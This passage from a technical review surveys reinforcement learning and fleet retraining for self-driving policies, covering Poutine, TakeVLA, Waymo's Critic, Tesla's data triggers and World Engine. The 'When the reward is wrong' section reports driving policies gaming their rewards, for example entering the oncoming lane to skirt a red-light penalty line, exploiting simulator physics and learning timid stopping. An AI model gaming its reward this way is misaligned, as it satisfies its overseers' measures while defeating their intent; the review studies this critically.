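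Xiaomi has also run the teacher on a small fleet of real cars, using ordinary perception software to supply the positions of other road users. The company shows the teacher driving in dense city traffic but gives no crash or takeover rates.

### Learning from human marks

Reinforcement learning can also work without a simulator if people have scored possible plans in advance. *Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) used raters' scores for the 479 validation scenes in WOD-E2E, Waymo's dataset of rare events. Its policy, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, first learned by imitation from 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan and 11 hours of Waymo's rare scenes. It then generated eight plans per scene, and GRPO favoured those closest to highly scored paths.

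Poutine's last training stage, reinforcement learning, took 12 hours on four graphics processors and raised its score on Waymo's hidden test scenes from 7.91 to 7.99 on a scale from 4 to 10. Poutine had the highest score in Waymo's 2025 competition, but the version without reinforcement learning had the second highest. Most of Poutine's performance therefore came from imitation and the general knowledge in the language model.

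The method needs no simulated world and uses human judgement instead of a formula for good driving. But the car doesn't carry out the plans during training, so the policy isn't trained to recover from its own errors. DiffusionDriveV2's results suggest that training on isolated plans can even make closed-loop driving worse.

### When the reward is wrong

A hand-written reward leaves out some of what makes driving good, and a policy can exploit those omissions. If a reward penalises accidents but gives little for progress, the easiest way to improve is to drive less. Waymo's policy trained without imitation covered only 71% to 78% of the distance the human drivers did. It also steered and accelerated abruptly, and in one scene it slowed in the middle of a junction and another car hit it from behind.

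Gigapixel's student had a milder form of the problem. In HUGSIM's most extreme scenes, where other drivers try to cause a collision, the version that chooses among 64 paths scored 21.6, while its imitation-trained counterpart scored 32.5. The student gave way to the aggressive drivers and often got stuck, while the imitation policy tended to drive fast enough to escape them. The lower score doesn't necessarily mean the student was less safe. Across all the tests, its average speed when it collided was 1.95 metres per second, compared with 5.27 for the imitation policy, which corresponds to about seven times as much kinetic energy for the imitation policy.

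A small reward for progress made Lu and colleagues' combined policy drive farther with little loss of safety, but a large reward made it drive worse. Developers have to find the right size for the reward by trial and error.

Policies also exploit errors in the rules. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, from the University of Tartu, followed GIGAFLOW's recipe on a map of Tartu. Its simulator represented each red light as a line across the lane entering the junction, with a penalty for crossing the line. The policy sometimes moved into the oncoming lane, drove past the end of the line, and entered the junction without that penalty. The reward also penalized driving against traffic, but at the test settings this penalty was only about 0.25 per second, compared with 1 for crossing the line.

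This trick accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the Tartu team examined. The other 84% mostly happened when the light changed after the car had crossed the line, which CARLA counts as a violation but the training reward did not. The policy also had no reward for stopping at stop signs, so it stopped only if another vehicle was coming. In 14% of its stop-sign violations, it created a dangerous situation. Earlier versions had exploited the physics by taking sharp bends at speeds no real car could manage, until the team added a limit on tyre grip.

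GIGAFLOW itself ran very few red lights with what the Tartu team believes was a very similar reward, so reading a reward is not a reliable way to predict what a policy will learn from it.

Xiaomi's results show how a benchmark can encourage a bad reward. In a separate experiment, the team added a penalty for running red lights, and violations fell from 3.9% to 2.0% of the scenes in which the human driver had obeyed the light. But all six nuPlan scores also fell, by 1.2 to 3.1 points, because nuPlan does not count red-light violations. Choosing between the two policies by these scores alone would favor the one that runs more red lights. The teacher that Xiaomi reports as its main result has no red-light penalty in its reward.

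Yang and colleagues warn that a policy can raise its combined score by exploiting one easy component, and they recommend reporting each component separately. Separate scores help detect this problem, but only in what somebody thought to measure.

The most common remedy is to keep some imitation, as RAD and Waymo's combined policy do, because human recordings include many habits that nobody wrote into the reward. A small amount of human data may be enough. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports that adding 30 minutes of human demonstrations to self-play on 100 maps reduced at-fault collisions in rule-driven traffic from 28.9% to 16.8%. Adding three hours reduced them only to 21.8%. More varied practice had a much larger effect, with self-play on 10,000 maps and no human data lowering the rate to 3.2%.

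*SPACeR* (2025) uses a large model of human driving to reward human-like behaviour during self-play, because policies trained only with one another may develop habits that human drivers can't predict. Learned rewards can also cover qualities that are hard to put into a formula, such as whether a lane change looks natural. But the model that supplies these rewards is itself trained on data, so it may be least reliable in rare scenes.

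### Harder examples or new kinds of situation?

None of these studies removed a kind of situation from training and measured whether reinforcement learning improved driving in it. Lu and colleagues tested on the hardest 1% of scenes, but these came from the same city and fleet as the training data. Gao and colleagues tested on new recordings of the same kind of dense traffic as in training. Poutine's test scenes were new but belonged to the same categories of rare event as its training scenes. GIGAFLOW had trained on CARLA's maps before its tests there.

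The HUGSIM results come closest to testing the model in unfamiliar conditions. Xiaomi's student had never trained in that simulator, which uses scenes from four datasets recorded in different places with different cameras. Good scores there are evidence that the driving carries over to new streets and new images. But the events are mostly familiar, such as a car ahead braking suddenly or an oncoming car passing too close. Xiaomi also published pictures in which its image network separates unusual obstacles from the road surface more clearly than a general-purpose network does, but it did not test whether the car avoids them more often.

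Reinforcement learning lets a policy practice the situations its training world contains. It can turn a near miss recorded once into thousands of varied attempts, and systems such as World Engine try to focus that practice on the policy's own failures. The policies tested in Fail2Drive did worst when there was a wall across the road or a pedestrian walking along the lane. Before reinforcement learning could help with these cases, somebody would have to add them to the simulator or show that practice with other obstacles is enough.

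## How are vehicles meant to learn from the situations they meet?

Cars on public roads meet situations that nobody thought to put in a simulator, and the proposal is to turn those situations into training data. When a car handles one badly, it saves a recording. The developer trains a better policy on the recording and sends that policy to the whole fleet in a software update. Waymo and Tesla both describe such a cycle, but their accounts don't measure how much each round improves the driving. In simulation, three rounds of retraining on takeovers raised one policy's success rate from 65% to 74%.

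### What "self-improvement" can mean

People use "self-improvement" for three arrangements. In on-vehicle learning, a car adjusts its own policy as it drives. In automatic fleet learning, cars upload events to a data centre, where software selects and labels them and retrains a policy that all the cars share. In a human-directed cycle, engineers identify a type of failure, collect recordings of it from the fleet, retrain the policy and decide when to release it.

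Commercial fleets learn partly automatically and partly under human direction. Waymo automates much of the review and labelling, leaves the hardest cases to engineers, and requires a safety review before release. None of the accounts from Waymo, Tesla or Wayve describes a customer's car changing its own policy between updates, so a car that misjudges a junction would keep the same policy until the next update.

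There are good reasons to keep each car's policy fixed. A car driven 12,000 miles a year would meet a once-per-million-miles event about once in 83 years, so it could learn far more from the rest of the fleet than from its own experience. And if every car changed its policy separately, the developer would not have tested any of the versions in use.

### Learning on the vehicle

On-vehicle learning can work for a simple task. In the first use of deep reinforcement learning on a full-sized car, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues trained a small electric car to follow a lane on 250 metres of private road. They described the work in *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), a title shared by KE:SAI's 2026 work. The network started from random weights and received one camera image, the speed and the steering angle. It earned reward for forward speed until the safety driver intervened, so the best policy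 drove farthest without help. Random noise in the commands made the car try different actions. After each intervention, the onboard computer updated the network for about 25 seconds while the driver put the car back in the lane.

Driving straight ahead at constant speed would have needed 11 interventions on that road. After 37 minutes of training, the network needed one. A version that first compressed each image learned to drive the whole road in 15 minutes, from 11 attempts covering 196 metres in total.

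If another driver wanted to use the road, the safety driver took over and had the software discard the attempt and restore the earlier weights. Otherwise, training would have penalised good driving.

Kendall and colleagues foresaw that as a policy improves, interventions become rarer, so this reward gives it less to learn from. They also noted that a policy could get more reward by avoiding difficult turns. *Learning to Drive (L2D) as a Low-Cost Benchmark for Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Viitala, Boney and colleagues, 2020) repeated the approach with miniature cars, which learned to drive around small tracks in under five minutes. Neither experiment tested rare events in traffic.

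Kendall now runs Wayve, which soon began using recorded driving. According to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*, a model learned to drive around the block and respond to traffic lights from less than 40 hours of recordings by employees in Cambridge.

### One event, from the road to the update

Suppose a car is driving itself under its owner's supervision and approaches a mattress that leans against a barrier and sticks out into the lane. The car doesn't slow down, so the owner brakes.

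Something on the car must first trigger a recording. The owner's braking is easy to detect, but many failures have no such signal. Nebula's *Tesla patents system to pick which car sensor data helps train its AI* summarises a patent, granted in November 2026, for another kind of trigger. Software checks the main network's internal results for signs that the network can't classify what the sensors detect. If there are any, a second network, trained to recognise one target such as a type of object, scores the scene, and the car sends the data if the score passes a threshold. Tesla filed the application in 2019, and the patent does not prove that its cars work this way.

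This trigger would miss mistakes that a network makes with high confidence, such as taking Fail2Drive's picture of a road for a real one. Somebody also has to choose the targets in advance. If a car passes a cyclist much too closely, but the owner doesn't react and nobody is hurt, there may be no recording, and retraining could then correct the failure only by luck.

The car then has to upload the recording. Tesla's *Customer Privacy Notice* states that cars don't record continuously. Clips for fleet learning last at most 30 seconds, and the car sends them only if the owner has agreed to share data. A crash or airbag deployment produces a separate clip linked to the car. Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure* warns that battery power and poor connections can limit the data, and that a recording may not capture the whole event. If the mattress fell off a lorry a minute earlier, a 30-second clip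 would not include the fall.

Next, engineers or software have to work out why the owner braked. The network may have failed to detect the mattress, or detected it and planned a path through it. Perhaps the owner only wanted to take the next exit. Kendall's safety driver could mark an irrelevant takeover on the spot, but Tesla's fleet-learning clips are anonymous, so engineers presumably can't ask the owner. If they misdiagnose the cause, they could collect pictures of mattresses when the error was in the planning.

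One clip adds little to a training set, so developers search the fleet for similar ones. 42HOW's *Tesla's AI Day from the Perspective of a Layperson* (2021) describes how snow falling from a snowplough could cover a car's camera. Tesla collected other recordings with poor visibility from its fleet and automatically labelled nearly 10,000 of them in less than a week. Inside Autonomous Vehicles reports that Tesla also added 14,000 videos to its training set because cars were braking for vehicles parked beside the road. Poor visibility and parked cars are common, but a search for something rarer, such as a mattress leaning against a barrier, might find only a few clips.

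Training on the clip also requires a correct action for the model to learn. The owner's emergency braking shows only what to do at the last moment, not how the car should have approached the mattress.

During retraining, developers mix new recordings with old ones so that the policy keeps its earlier skills. Lai, Ohn-Bar and colleagues, in *Uncertainty-Guided Never-Ending Learning to Drive*, use the objective

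*L* = (1/*n*) *L*_new + (1 − 1/*n*) *L*_memory,

where *n* is the number of video collections the policy has received so far. The tenth collection gets only 10% of the weight, and a memory of selected older examples gets the rest. Too much weight on new clips can damage earlier skills, while too little can leave the response to the mattress unchanged.

One method is close to fully automatic learning. Five networks use only the video to estimate how the car moved, and the clips on which they disagree most go into memory after software smooths the estimates. The resulting policy did better than other continual-learning methods in tests across datasets. But because it learns by copying the drivers in web videos, it can't learn from them to correct a mistake that they also make.

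The developer then tests the new policy in simulation, on the original event and on many others, because a policy that avoids the mattress might still hit a sofa.

Finally, somebody has to approve the release. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) lists twelve acceptance criteria that the company applies before major changes, including safety-relevant software updates. Until the release, the fleet keeps driving with the old policy. Afterwards, the developer can confirm the repair on the road only if cars encounter more mattresses and report what happened. Lai and colleagues describe a common pattern in which the retrained policy fails in another unfamiliar situation and the work starts again.

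### TakeVLA and the second before a takeover

In *Learning from Mistakes* (March 2026), Gao, Liu and colleagues introduced TakeVLA, a method that addresses the problem of late correction. They applied it to SimLingo, which writes a short driving decision with a reason and then plans a path based on that text. The expert that took over was a rule-based program rather than a human, and it had access to the true positions of all road users in CARLA.

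The expert took over in three cases:

- It wanted to slow down behind another vehicle, but the policy had not responded for half a second.
- The car would hit something within one second if everything kept moving at the same speed.
- The car was stuck in dense traffic after missing chances to change lanes.

Each takeover lasted 2.5 seconds. As in DAgger, the data came from states that the policy itself had reached. TakeVLA also trains on the second before the takeover, while the policy was still making its mistake, whereas earlier methods trained only on what happened after the takeover.

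There is no expert action to copy during that second, so the team gave the policy only a better text, written according to the reason for the takeover. "Decelerate to stay behind" might become "Stop now to avoid a collision". The loss for each example is

*L* = *L*_text + (1 − *m*) *L*_action,

where *m* is 1 for examples from before the takeover and 0 for all others. Because SimLingo plans its path from the text, learning to write the warning earlier also makes it brake earlier. In this supervised step, 20% of the examples came from takeovers and 80% from the original training data. Larger shares of takeover data gave worse results, and using nothing else gave the worst.

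In the reinforcement step, the team rebuilt the takeover scenes as moving boxes and simulated two seconds of driving in each. The other vehicles repeated their recorded movements. The policy produced eight texts with matching paths for each scene, and GRPO favoured the ones with more reward. At each of the simulated steps, *τ*, which were a fifth of a second apart, the reward was

*r* = −(distance from the expert's path) − 30 × (1 if the car overlaps another road user, otherwise 0),

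and the total was the sum of 0.9^*τ* × *r*. Staying one metre from the expert's path for the full two seconds would cost about 6.9 points. Overlapping another vehicle at a single step, one second into the scene, would cost 17.7. A KL penalty kept the policy close to the result of the supervised step.

The team repeated the whole process three times. In each round, the latest policy drove CARLA's training routes and produced about 40,000 examples from takeovers and 10,000 from the seconds before them. The tests used Bench2Drive's 220 separate routes.

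| Training | Driving score | Success rate | Average time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo without further training | 84.8 | 64.8% | 7.23 s |
| Round 1: takeover recordings | 86.2 | 68.5% | 7.56 s |
| With more urgent texts | 86.7 | 68.0% | 7.53 s |
| With the second before the takeover | 87.3 | 68.4% | 7.99 s |
| With reinforcement learning | 87.8 | 68.8% | 8.16 s |
| After round 3 | 89.7 | 73.7% | 8.08 s |

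Time to collision is the distance to a road user ahead divided by the closing speed. Its average over all the road users the car approached rose by 11.8% over the three rounds. Slower driving probably doesn't explain this, because the car's speed relative to the surrounding traffic hardly changed.

Most of the first round's gain in success came from imitating the expert after takeovers. Training on the second before each takeover mainly gave the car more time to react. Reinforcement learning added less than half a percentage point to the success rate, which could easily be chance, since SimLingo's success rate varies by about two points between runs on this benchmark. Its effect on the time to collision depended on the reward, and without the collision penalty the average fell to 7.54 seconds. The team tested the individual steps only in the first round, so it is unclear how much reinforcement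 learning contributed to the later gains.

TakeVLA also depended less on a hand-written rule that pushes SimLingo's car forward when it has stood still too long. Without the rule, TakeVLA's success rate was 68.2%, compared with 55.5% for the original policy. But on routes that required giving way, both policies succeeded only half the time. The time to collision stopped improving after the first round, which Gao, Liu and colleagues attribute to the expert's use of information that the front camera can't provide.

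These results show that repeatedly retraining a policy on its own failures can work when a reliable expert takes over at well-defined moments. Human drivers are less consistent and rarely record their reasons. The tests also covered only CARLA's standard situations. The closest evidence for unfamiliar obstacles is SimLingo's improvement on Fail2Drive after RoG-DAgger, which used a similar expert.

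### What Waymo, Tesla and Wayve describe

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains how the company reviews its driving with a set of models called the Critic. A large version produces judgements that train a smaller one, which needs little enough computing power to search the fleet's logs for bad driving. The Critic checks both road and simulated driving for safety problems, traffic violations, rough braking and poor progress through turns.

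Waymo uses the Critic in two learning loops. In simulation, it helps train the driving policy by reinforcement learning. On the road, it flags poor driving, and Waymo then generates a better response to the same event and adds it to the training data. The new policy must pass simulator tests, in which the Critic checks the fix, and then pass the safety review. Waymo also uses feedback from riders and local communities in this process.

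Waymo says the Critic keeps the driving system from "grading its own homework", but the driving system, the simulator and the Critic are all based on the same underlying model. If that model misinterprets an unusual object, the car may drive badly and the Critic may find nothing wrong. Complaints from riders are a more independent check. Neither of Waymo's accounts gives the share of dangerous events that the Critic catches, its rate of false alarms, or how often a repair works on the road. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, reports that Waymo published the first account to build trust after its cars were involved in the deaths of pets.

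Tesla has a much larger source of recordings. Merritt (2025), summarising a talk by Ashok Elluswamy, reports that the fleet can provide 500 years of driving every day, or about 4.4 million hours. Triggers pick out rare cases, such as complicated junctions and unpredictable behaviour. Tesla's cars don't record continuously, so the quality of the triggers matters more than the amount of driving.

Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice* adds that a clip can also come from a rider using the emergency stop. None of these documents gives the number of useful clips, the share of failures the triggers miss, or the improvement after an update. Tesla's *AI & Robotics* page says a full build of 48 networks takes 70,000 GPU hours. This setup seems to predate the single network introduced with version 12.

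Wayve trains on simulated data and recordings from its test cars and partners. According to ZenML's summary of a talk by the company, Wayve uses AI to select recordings because there are too many for people to sort. The company's February 2026 funding announcement, published by Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, mentions data from more than 70 countries.

*Wayve's latest data makes the case for generalizable AI driving* (James, 2025) reports Wayve's measurement that 500 hours of American driving brought its model close to its performance in the United Kingdom. This is evidence that a policy can adapt quickly to the unfamiliar signs and road layouts that come up constantly in a new country, but it doesn't measure how well the policy learns from an event that happens once per million miles.

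### What takeovers leave out

Takeovers depend on what human drivers notice and tolerate, so they are a biased sample of a policy's failures. Suppose a policy hesitates at a junction 100 times and passes a cyclist too closely 100 times. If owners take over in 90% of the hesitations and 10% of the close passes, the company gets 90 recordings of hesitation and 10 of close passes, and the more dangerous mistake looks nine times rarer than the harmless one. Engineers could correct the counts by dividing each by its takeover rate, but they would need to know those rates, and no correction can recover a mistake that never prompts a takeover.

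Owners may also switch the system off before a difficult stretch of road, which leaves no record of how it would have driven there. When a driver takes over, there is no way to observe what the car would have done next. It might have braked by itself half a second later, or it might have hit the mattress.

TakeVLA avoids some of this bias by applying the same rules everywhere, but none of its three rules would detect a car running a red light at an empty junction.

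A driverless car has nobody at the wheel to take over, so its developer has to rely on crashes, hard braking, riders' emergency stops and automated reviews such as the Critic. Waymo argues that driverless miles are still more informative, because supervising humans may unconsciously smooth over novel situations. This is plausible, since a driverless recording continues until the car has dealt with the problem or failed. But the recording contains no human correction, so the developer has to work out a better response. Waymo gives no measurement comparing the two kinds of data, and its argument also favours its own business over companies that started with driver assistance.

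Takeovers can still be useful for training despite this bias, but a drop in takeovers is weak evidence that unnoticed failures are dropping too. Tesla now has both supervised cars and robotaxis, so it could compare them on the same roads with the same software. If a failure were common among the robotaxis but rare in owners' takeovers, owners would probably be overlooking or tolerating it.

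## Can a policy practise its own failures in simulation?

A recording of a failure shows only one version of what went wrong. If engineers rebuild the scene in a simulator, the policy can drive through it many times, and the other drivers can behave differently each time. World Engine, a system released in June 2026, used this method to raise a policy's success rate on hard scenes from 74% to 89%, while further training on ordinary recordings did not improve it. But some policies trained this way avoid crashes mainly by driving cautiously. A simulator built from recordings also limits practice to the kinds of events that someone has recorded or thought to add.

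### Finding the failures

*World Engine* (2026), by Li, Chen and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong, Huawei and other institutions, starts with a policy trained by imitation. The policy plans a path for each scene in its training recordings. A simple simulator containing only maps and boxes moves the car along that path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. If the car hits something or leaves the road, the scene goes on a list for further practice. The listed scenes are realistic because they come from real driving, and they are the ones where this policy has most to learn.

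In the main experiment, the team trained a fairly small policy, with 58 million weights, on about 52,000 scenes from nuPlan. The policy failed in 5,340 of them, roughly one in ten. Waymo's collection of rare events covers less than 0.03% of driving. Most of the scenes that World Engine calls "long-tail" are therefore scenes that this policy had not mastered, rather than scenes that are rare in Waymo's sense. The test scenes, which the team chose in a similar way, include junctions, traffic lights, stop signs and plain lane following.

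### Rebuilding the street

World Engine rebuilds each failed scene with 3D Gaussian splatting, the technique that RAD also uses. Each soft-edged blob, or Gaussian, has a position, a size along three axes, an orientation, an opacity and a colour that can change with the viewing direction. To draw a pixel, the software projects the blobs onto the image and blends those that cover the pixel, starting with the nearest:

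*C* = *c*₁*α*₁ + *c*₂*α*₂(1 − *α*₁) + *c*₃*α*₃(1 − *α*₁)(1 − *α*₂) + …

Here *c* is a blob's colour and *α* is its opacity at that pixel. If the nearest blob is red with an opacity of 0.6 and the next is grey with an opacity of 0.5, the pixel is 60% red and 20% grey, and the remaining 20% comes from whatever lies behind them.

Photographs alone leave distances uncertain, so the software fits the blobs to lidar measurements as well as to the recorded images. It compares the drawn depth, *d*, with the measured depth, *d*₀, using the penalty |1/*d* − 1/*d*₀|. A one-metre error counts about 85 times as much at 5 metres as at 50 metres, so the software reconstructs the nearest parts of the street most accurately.

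Each vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist has its own group of blobs, separate from the buildings and the road, so the simulator can move or remove one car without changing the rest of the scene. A reconstruction normally covers 11 seconds, three before the key moment and eight after it.

The images get worse as the simulated car moves away from the original path, because the cameras never recorded the street from there. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting flaws may affect what the policy learns. This is a particular problem for emergency manoeuvres, because a policy that swerves into the next lane gets worse images than one that brakes and stays on the original path.

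### Changing the traffic

World Engine next uses a diffusion model to create new versions of the traffic. The model works much like the part of Alpamayo 1 that turns random numbers into a path, but it produces paths for all road users at once. During training, the software adds a different amount of noise to each road user's movements at each moment, and the model learns to recover the noisy parts from the clean ones. To create a new version of a scene, the software keeps the past movements and chosen destinations clean and fills everything else with noise. The model then produces movements that connect the past movements to the destinations.

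World Engine chooses the destinations in two ways. In a "scenario copy", it shifts the destination of each nearby road user by less than a metre to create a slightly different version of the same event. In an "intent attack", it picks one of the three road users nearest the car and sends it to within a metre or two of the car's own destination, so a driver who stayed in the next lane in the recording may now cut in.

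At each step, simple corrections push overlapping vehicles apart, smooth their paths and pull stray vehicles back towards a lane. The software then rejects any version in which a vehicle leaves the road or a crash is unavoidable from the start. It stops once it has, for example, ten valid versions of a scene, or after 30 failures in a row.

### What the reward favours

In the last stage, the policy drives in these scenes and learns by reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty that keeps it close to the original policy. The software keeps mainly the moments at or near a failure, 31,508 of them in the nuPlan experiment, and mixes them with real recordings. The reward is

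*r* = *c* × *d* × (5*p* + 5*t* + 2*k*) / 12.

The value of *c* is 0 if the car causes a collision with a moving road user, 0.5 if it hits one fixed object, and 1 otherwise. The value of *d* is 0 if the car leaves the permitted road area and 1 otherwise. Progress, *p*, ranges from 0 to 1. The value of *t* is 1 if the car stays more than a second away from any predicted collision, and *k* is 1 if the ride is comfortable; both are otherwise 0.

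A car that drives perfectly scores 1, and one that hits another vehicle scores 0. A car that stays safely stopped scores (0 + 5 + 2)/12, or about 0.58, as does one that makes full progress but has a near miss. Li and colleagues deliberately gave progress and distance from a collision equal weight, because the policy might otherwise learn to stop permanently or to rush ahead despite near misses.

If driving on leads either to a crash or to a perfect score, its expected reward is higher than that of standing still as long as the chance of a crash is below 42%. That threshold is far too high for a real road, but World Engine's policy practises on scenes where the original policy crashed. If driving on usually ends in a crash in those scenes, the policy can get more reward by stopping, and it may learn to stop in safe scenes too.

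### Fewer crashes on nuPlan, and some timid driving

The team tested the policies on 288 scenes from nuPlan's separate test recordings, chosen because baseline policies were likely to fail in them. Each closed-loop test lasted four seconds, and the car succeeded if it neither collided nor left the road. In the table, progress is relative to the human driver's, and the overall score combines safety, progress and comfort. Both scores are out of 100. The open-loop score is NAVSIM's, for the same kind of hard scene.

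| Further training | Open-loop score | Success | Progress | Overall closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 47.14 | 73.66% | 46.71 | 60.98 |
| Imitation on failed scenes | 52.55 | 74.51% | 47.59 | 61.87 |
| Common recordings | 49.36 | 69.63% | 51.02 | 60.21 |
| Recordings of failed scenes | 59.20 | 73.35% | 51.86 | 62.78 |
| Synthetic replays of failed scenes | 62.69 | 87.20% | 32.49 | 63.22 |
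| Driving in failed scenes, without generated traffic | 61.88 | 77.96% | 56.74 | 67.33 |
| World Engine in full | 59.83 | 88.89% | 47.66 | 70.12 |

World Engine cut the number of failed scenes from about 76 to 32. Extra training on recordings of ordinary driving lowered the success rate by four percentage points, or about 12 scenes. That drop might be due to chance, but there is no sign that the extra training helped. Training on recordings of the failed scenes raised the open-loop score almost to World Engine's level but did not change the success rate.

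The policy trained on synthetic replays avoided nearly as many crashes as the full system, with a difference of about five scenes, but its progress fell by 30%, from 46.71 to 32.49. It had apparently learned to avoid collisions by slowing down or stopping even when it didn't need to. This works very well in a four-second test, where a car that brakes and waits counts as a success, but on a real road the car would eventually have to move again.

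*World Engine* doesn't explain why the replays had this effect. One possible reason is that vehicles in a replay, like those in RAD's scenes, never make room for the car, so waiting is the safest choice the policy finds.

More cautious driving may also explain part of the full system's success. Adding generated traffic raised the success rate from 77.96% to 88.89% but lowered progress from 56.74 to 47.66, close to the base policy's figure. A crash ends the test early, so a policy that crashes less should get further on average. World Engine's policy completed 15 percentage points more scenes than the base policy but made hardly any more progress, which suggests that it drove more slowly in the scenes it completed. Some of that slowing is surely right, since a driver cutting in often requires it, but these averages don't distinguish it from needless braking.

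### A comparison with ten or fourteen times more data

Li and colleagues also trained base policies on between 12,000 and 103,000 scenes. With more data, results on common scenes improved steadily, but results on hard scenes began to level off. The policy that trained on about half the scenes and then practised in World Engine did better than the one that trained on all of them. This supports the view that practising on failures uses data more efficiently than collecting more scenes of every kind.

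The claims that attracted more attention go beyond the measurements. The main text of *World Engine* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states that matching the system by ordinary training would take about ten times more data, while a figure caption gives 14 times. The project's web page gives only the larger number. Ten times the base policy's data would be about 500,000 scenes and 14 times about 700,000, but the largest policy trained on 103,000. Both numbers come from extending a curve to five to seven times the amount of data at its last point.

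Such an estimate is very sensitive to the slope of the curve. If each doubling of the data adds the same number of percentage points to the success rate, matching World Engine's 15.2-point gain would take 14 times the data at 4 points per doubling, 10 times at 4.6 points and 34 times at 3 points. If the curve has a ceiling, as NVIDIA's researchers found for their camera-based policy, even unlimited ordinary data might not be enough.

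### Huawei's larger test

A method that helps a small policy may do little for one that already drives well. Huawei therefore tried World Engine on a policy from the development version of its commercial driving system. It first trained this policy on about 80,000 hours of driving from more than 100 cities, then trained it further on a mix of one million clips from World Engine and five million clips of common driving.

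Huawei tested both versions in closed-loop simulation on the computer that it installs in its cars. Each scenario lasted about 20 seconds.

| Type of scenario | Number | What Huawei counted | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare cut-ins | 643 | Collisions | 45.5% |
| Rare cut-ins | 643 | Dangerously short times to collision | 13.4% |
| Rare interactions | 1,206 | Collisions at junctions | 24.1% |
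| Rare interactions | 1,206 | Collisions with pedestrians and cyclists | 15.8% |
| Common driving | 10,986 | Collisions with fixed objects | 20.0% |
| Common driving | 10,986 | Collisions with moving road users | 13.2% |

All six measures improved, including those for common driving, which might have got worse if the policy had specialised in emergencies. In the paper, the 45.5% reduction in collisions applies only to the 643 cut-ins, the kind of event that intent attacks are designed to create. The other reductions in collisions are between 13% and 24%. Li and colleagues nevertheless feature the 45.5% on the project page as a reduction "across over 10,000" scenarios.

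Huawei published only relative reductions. A 45.5% reduction could be a fall from 110 collisions to 60 or from 11 to 6, and the second could easily be chance. The results also have no progress score, so readers can't check whether the policy became too cautious. The further training used 15,000 hours of processor time, compared with 40,000 for the original training, and Huawei doesn't report what the same amount of extra training on common clips would have achieved. The nuPlan experiment included that comparison, and common recordings brought no benefit there, but the result may differ for a much larger policy.

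Li and colleagues also tested Huawei's policy on public roads in Shanghai, but they drove only about 200 kilometres, which is far too little to measure a change in rare failures.

### Reasons to discount the gains

Choosing test scenes because a policy fails in them makes almost any other policy look better. Suppose two equally good policies each crash in 10 of 100 scenes, independently of each other. If the tester keeps only the 10 scenes where the first policy crashed, its success rate there is zero, while the second policy will succeed in about nine of them. The second policy then appears to have solved 90% of the first one's failures, even though it is no better overall.

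The effect in nuPlan must be much weaker than this, because the base policy succeeded in 74% of the chosen scenes. The other rows of the table show that training on common recordings, or on recordings of failed scenes, also changed the policy but didn't raise its success rate. If any change were enough to produce an improvement, these should have produced one. Selection may have added something to World Engine's 15 points, but it probably doesn't account for most of them. A closed-loop test on randomly chosen scenes would settle the question, but the nuPlan experiment doesn't include one.

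A more serious problem is that the team trained and tested the policy in the same simulator. The test scenes were new, but the same software rendered them and the same controller steered the car. If the blobs around a moving vehicle have a characteristic blur, the policy could learn to brake for the blur rather than for the vehicle. The formula for the overall test score is also almost the same as the reward, with the same weights for progress, distance from a collision and comfort. A high score therefore partly confirms that the policy learned what the team trained it to do.

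The traffic did differ between training and testing. In the test, the other vehicles followed a simple rule for keeping their distance within a lane, while the diffusion model generated some of those in training. The policy therefore can't have learned only how the test traffic behaves. But vehicles that follow that rule brake when the policy's car gets in their way, so the test doesn't cover the aggressive behaviour that World Engine was built to generate.

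World Engine also can't find failures in situations that nobody recorded. Li and colleagues give unusual road layouts and entirely new behaviour by other road users as examples. The traffic model can make a harmless lane change dangerous because the recording already contains a second car. If no recording contains a wall across the road or a mattress against a barrier, the base policy never encounters one, so it can't fail there and the scene never goes on the list. The team has tested only one round of practice, because further rounds tended to make its small policy unstable.

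### Adding a pedestrian who was never there

Engineers can get around the limits of the recordings by adding events that never happened in them. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) used 140 street scenes rebuilt from nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings. They placed a stationary vehicle beside the car's path and made a pedestrian step out from behind it.

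The team controlled the difficulty by setting how long before a collision the pedestrian came into view. For a car 4.8 metres long driving at 5 metres per second, a pedestrian who should appear 1.5 seconds before a collision has to come into view when the centre of the car is 2.4 + 1.5 × 5 = 9.9 metres from the crossing point. After each round of training, the software measured how often the policy failed at each level of difficulty and made more new scenes at the levels with the most failures. With equal amounts of training, plans avoided the pedestrian 75% of the time with this method, compared with 69% when the software made the same number of scenes at every level.

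Each scene also had a twin with the same stationary vehicle but no pedestrian. When the team left the twins out of the training data, the share of plans that avoided the pedestrian rose from 75% to 94%, but progress in the scenes without a pedestrian fell from 0.67 to 0.22 on a scale where 1 is normal. The policy had learned to brake near any stationary vehicle. This is much clearer evidence of timid driving than World Engine's averages, because there was nothing to brake for. It also suggests training on safe scenes that look almost the same as the dangerous ones.

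The experiment gives a reason to let policies practise by driving, too. One policy, AutoVLA, first learned by copying a rule-based expert, and its plans then avoided the pedestrian more than twice as often. But when it drove in the simulator, it hit the pedestrian in 75% of the tests, up from 36% before it copied the expert. After two rounds of closed-loop practice, it hit the pedestrian in 12% of the tests.

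Success in the simulator did not fully carry over to a real car. Luo and colleagues put another of their policies, ReCogDrive, in control of a full-sized vehicle's speed on a closed track and used a dummy as the pedestrian. Each version made five attempts:

| Version of ReCogDrive | Safe passages in simulation | Safe passages on the track | Speed when the dummy appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 15% | 1 of 5 | 4.0 m/s |
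| After copying the expert | 43% | 4 of 5 | 2.9 m/s |
| After closed-loop practice as well | 86% | 2 of 5 | 4.4 m/s |

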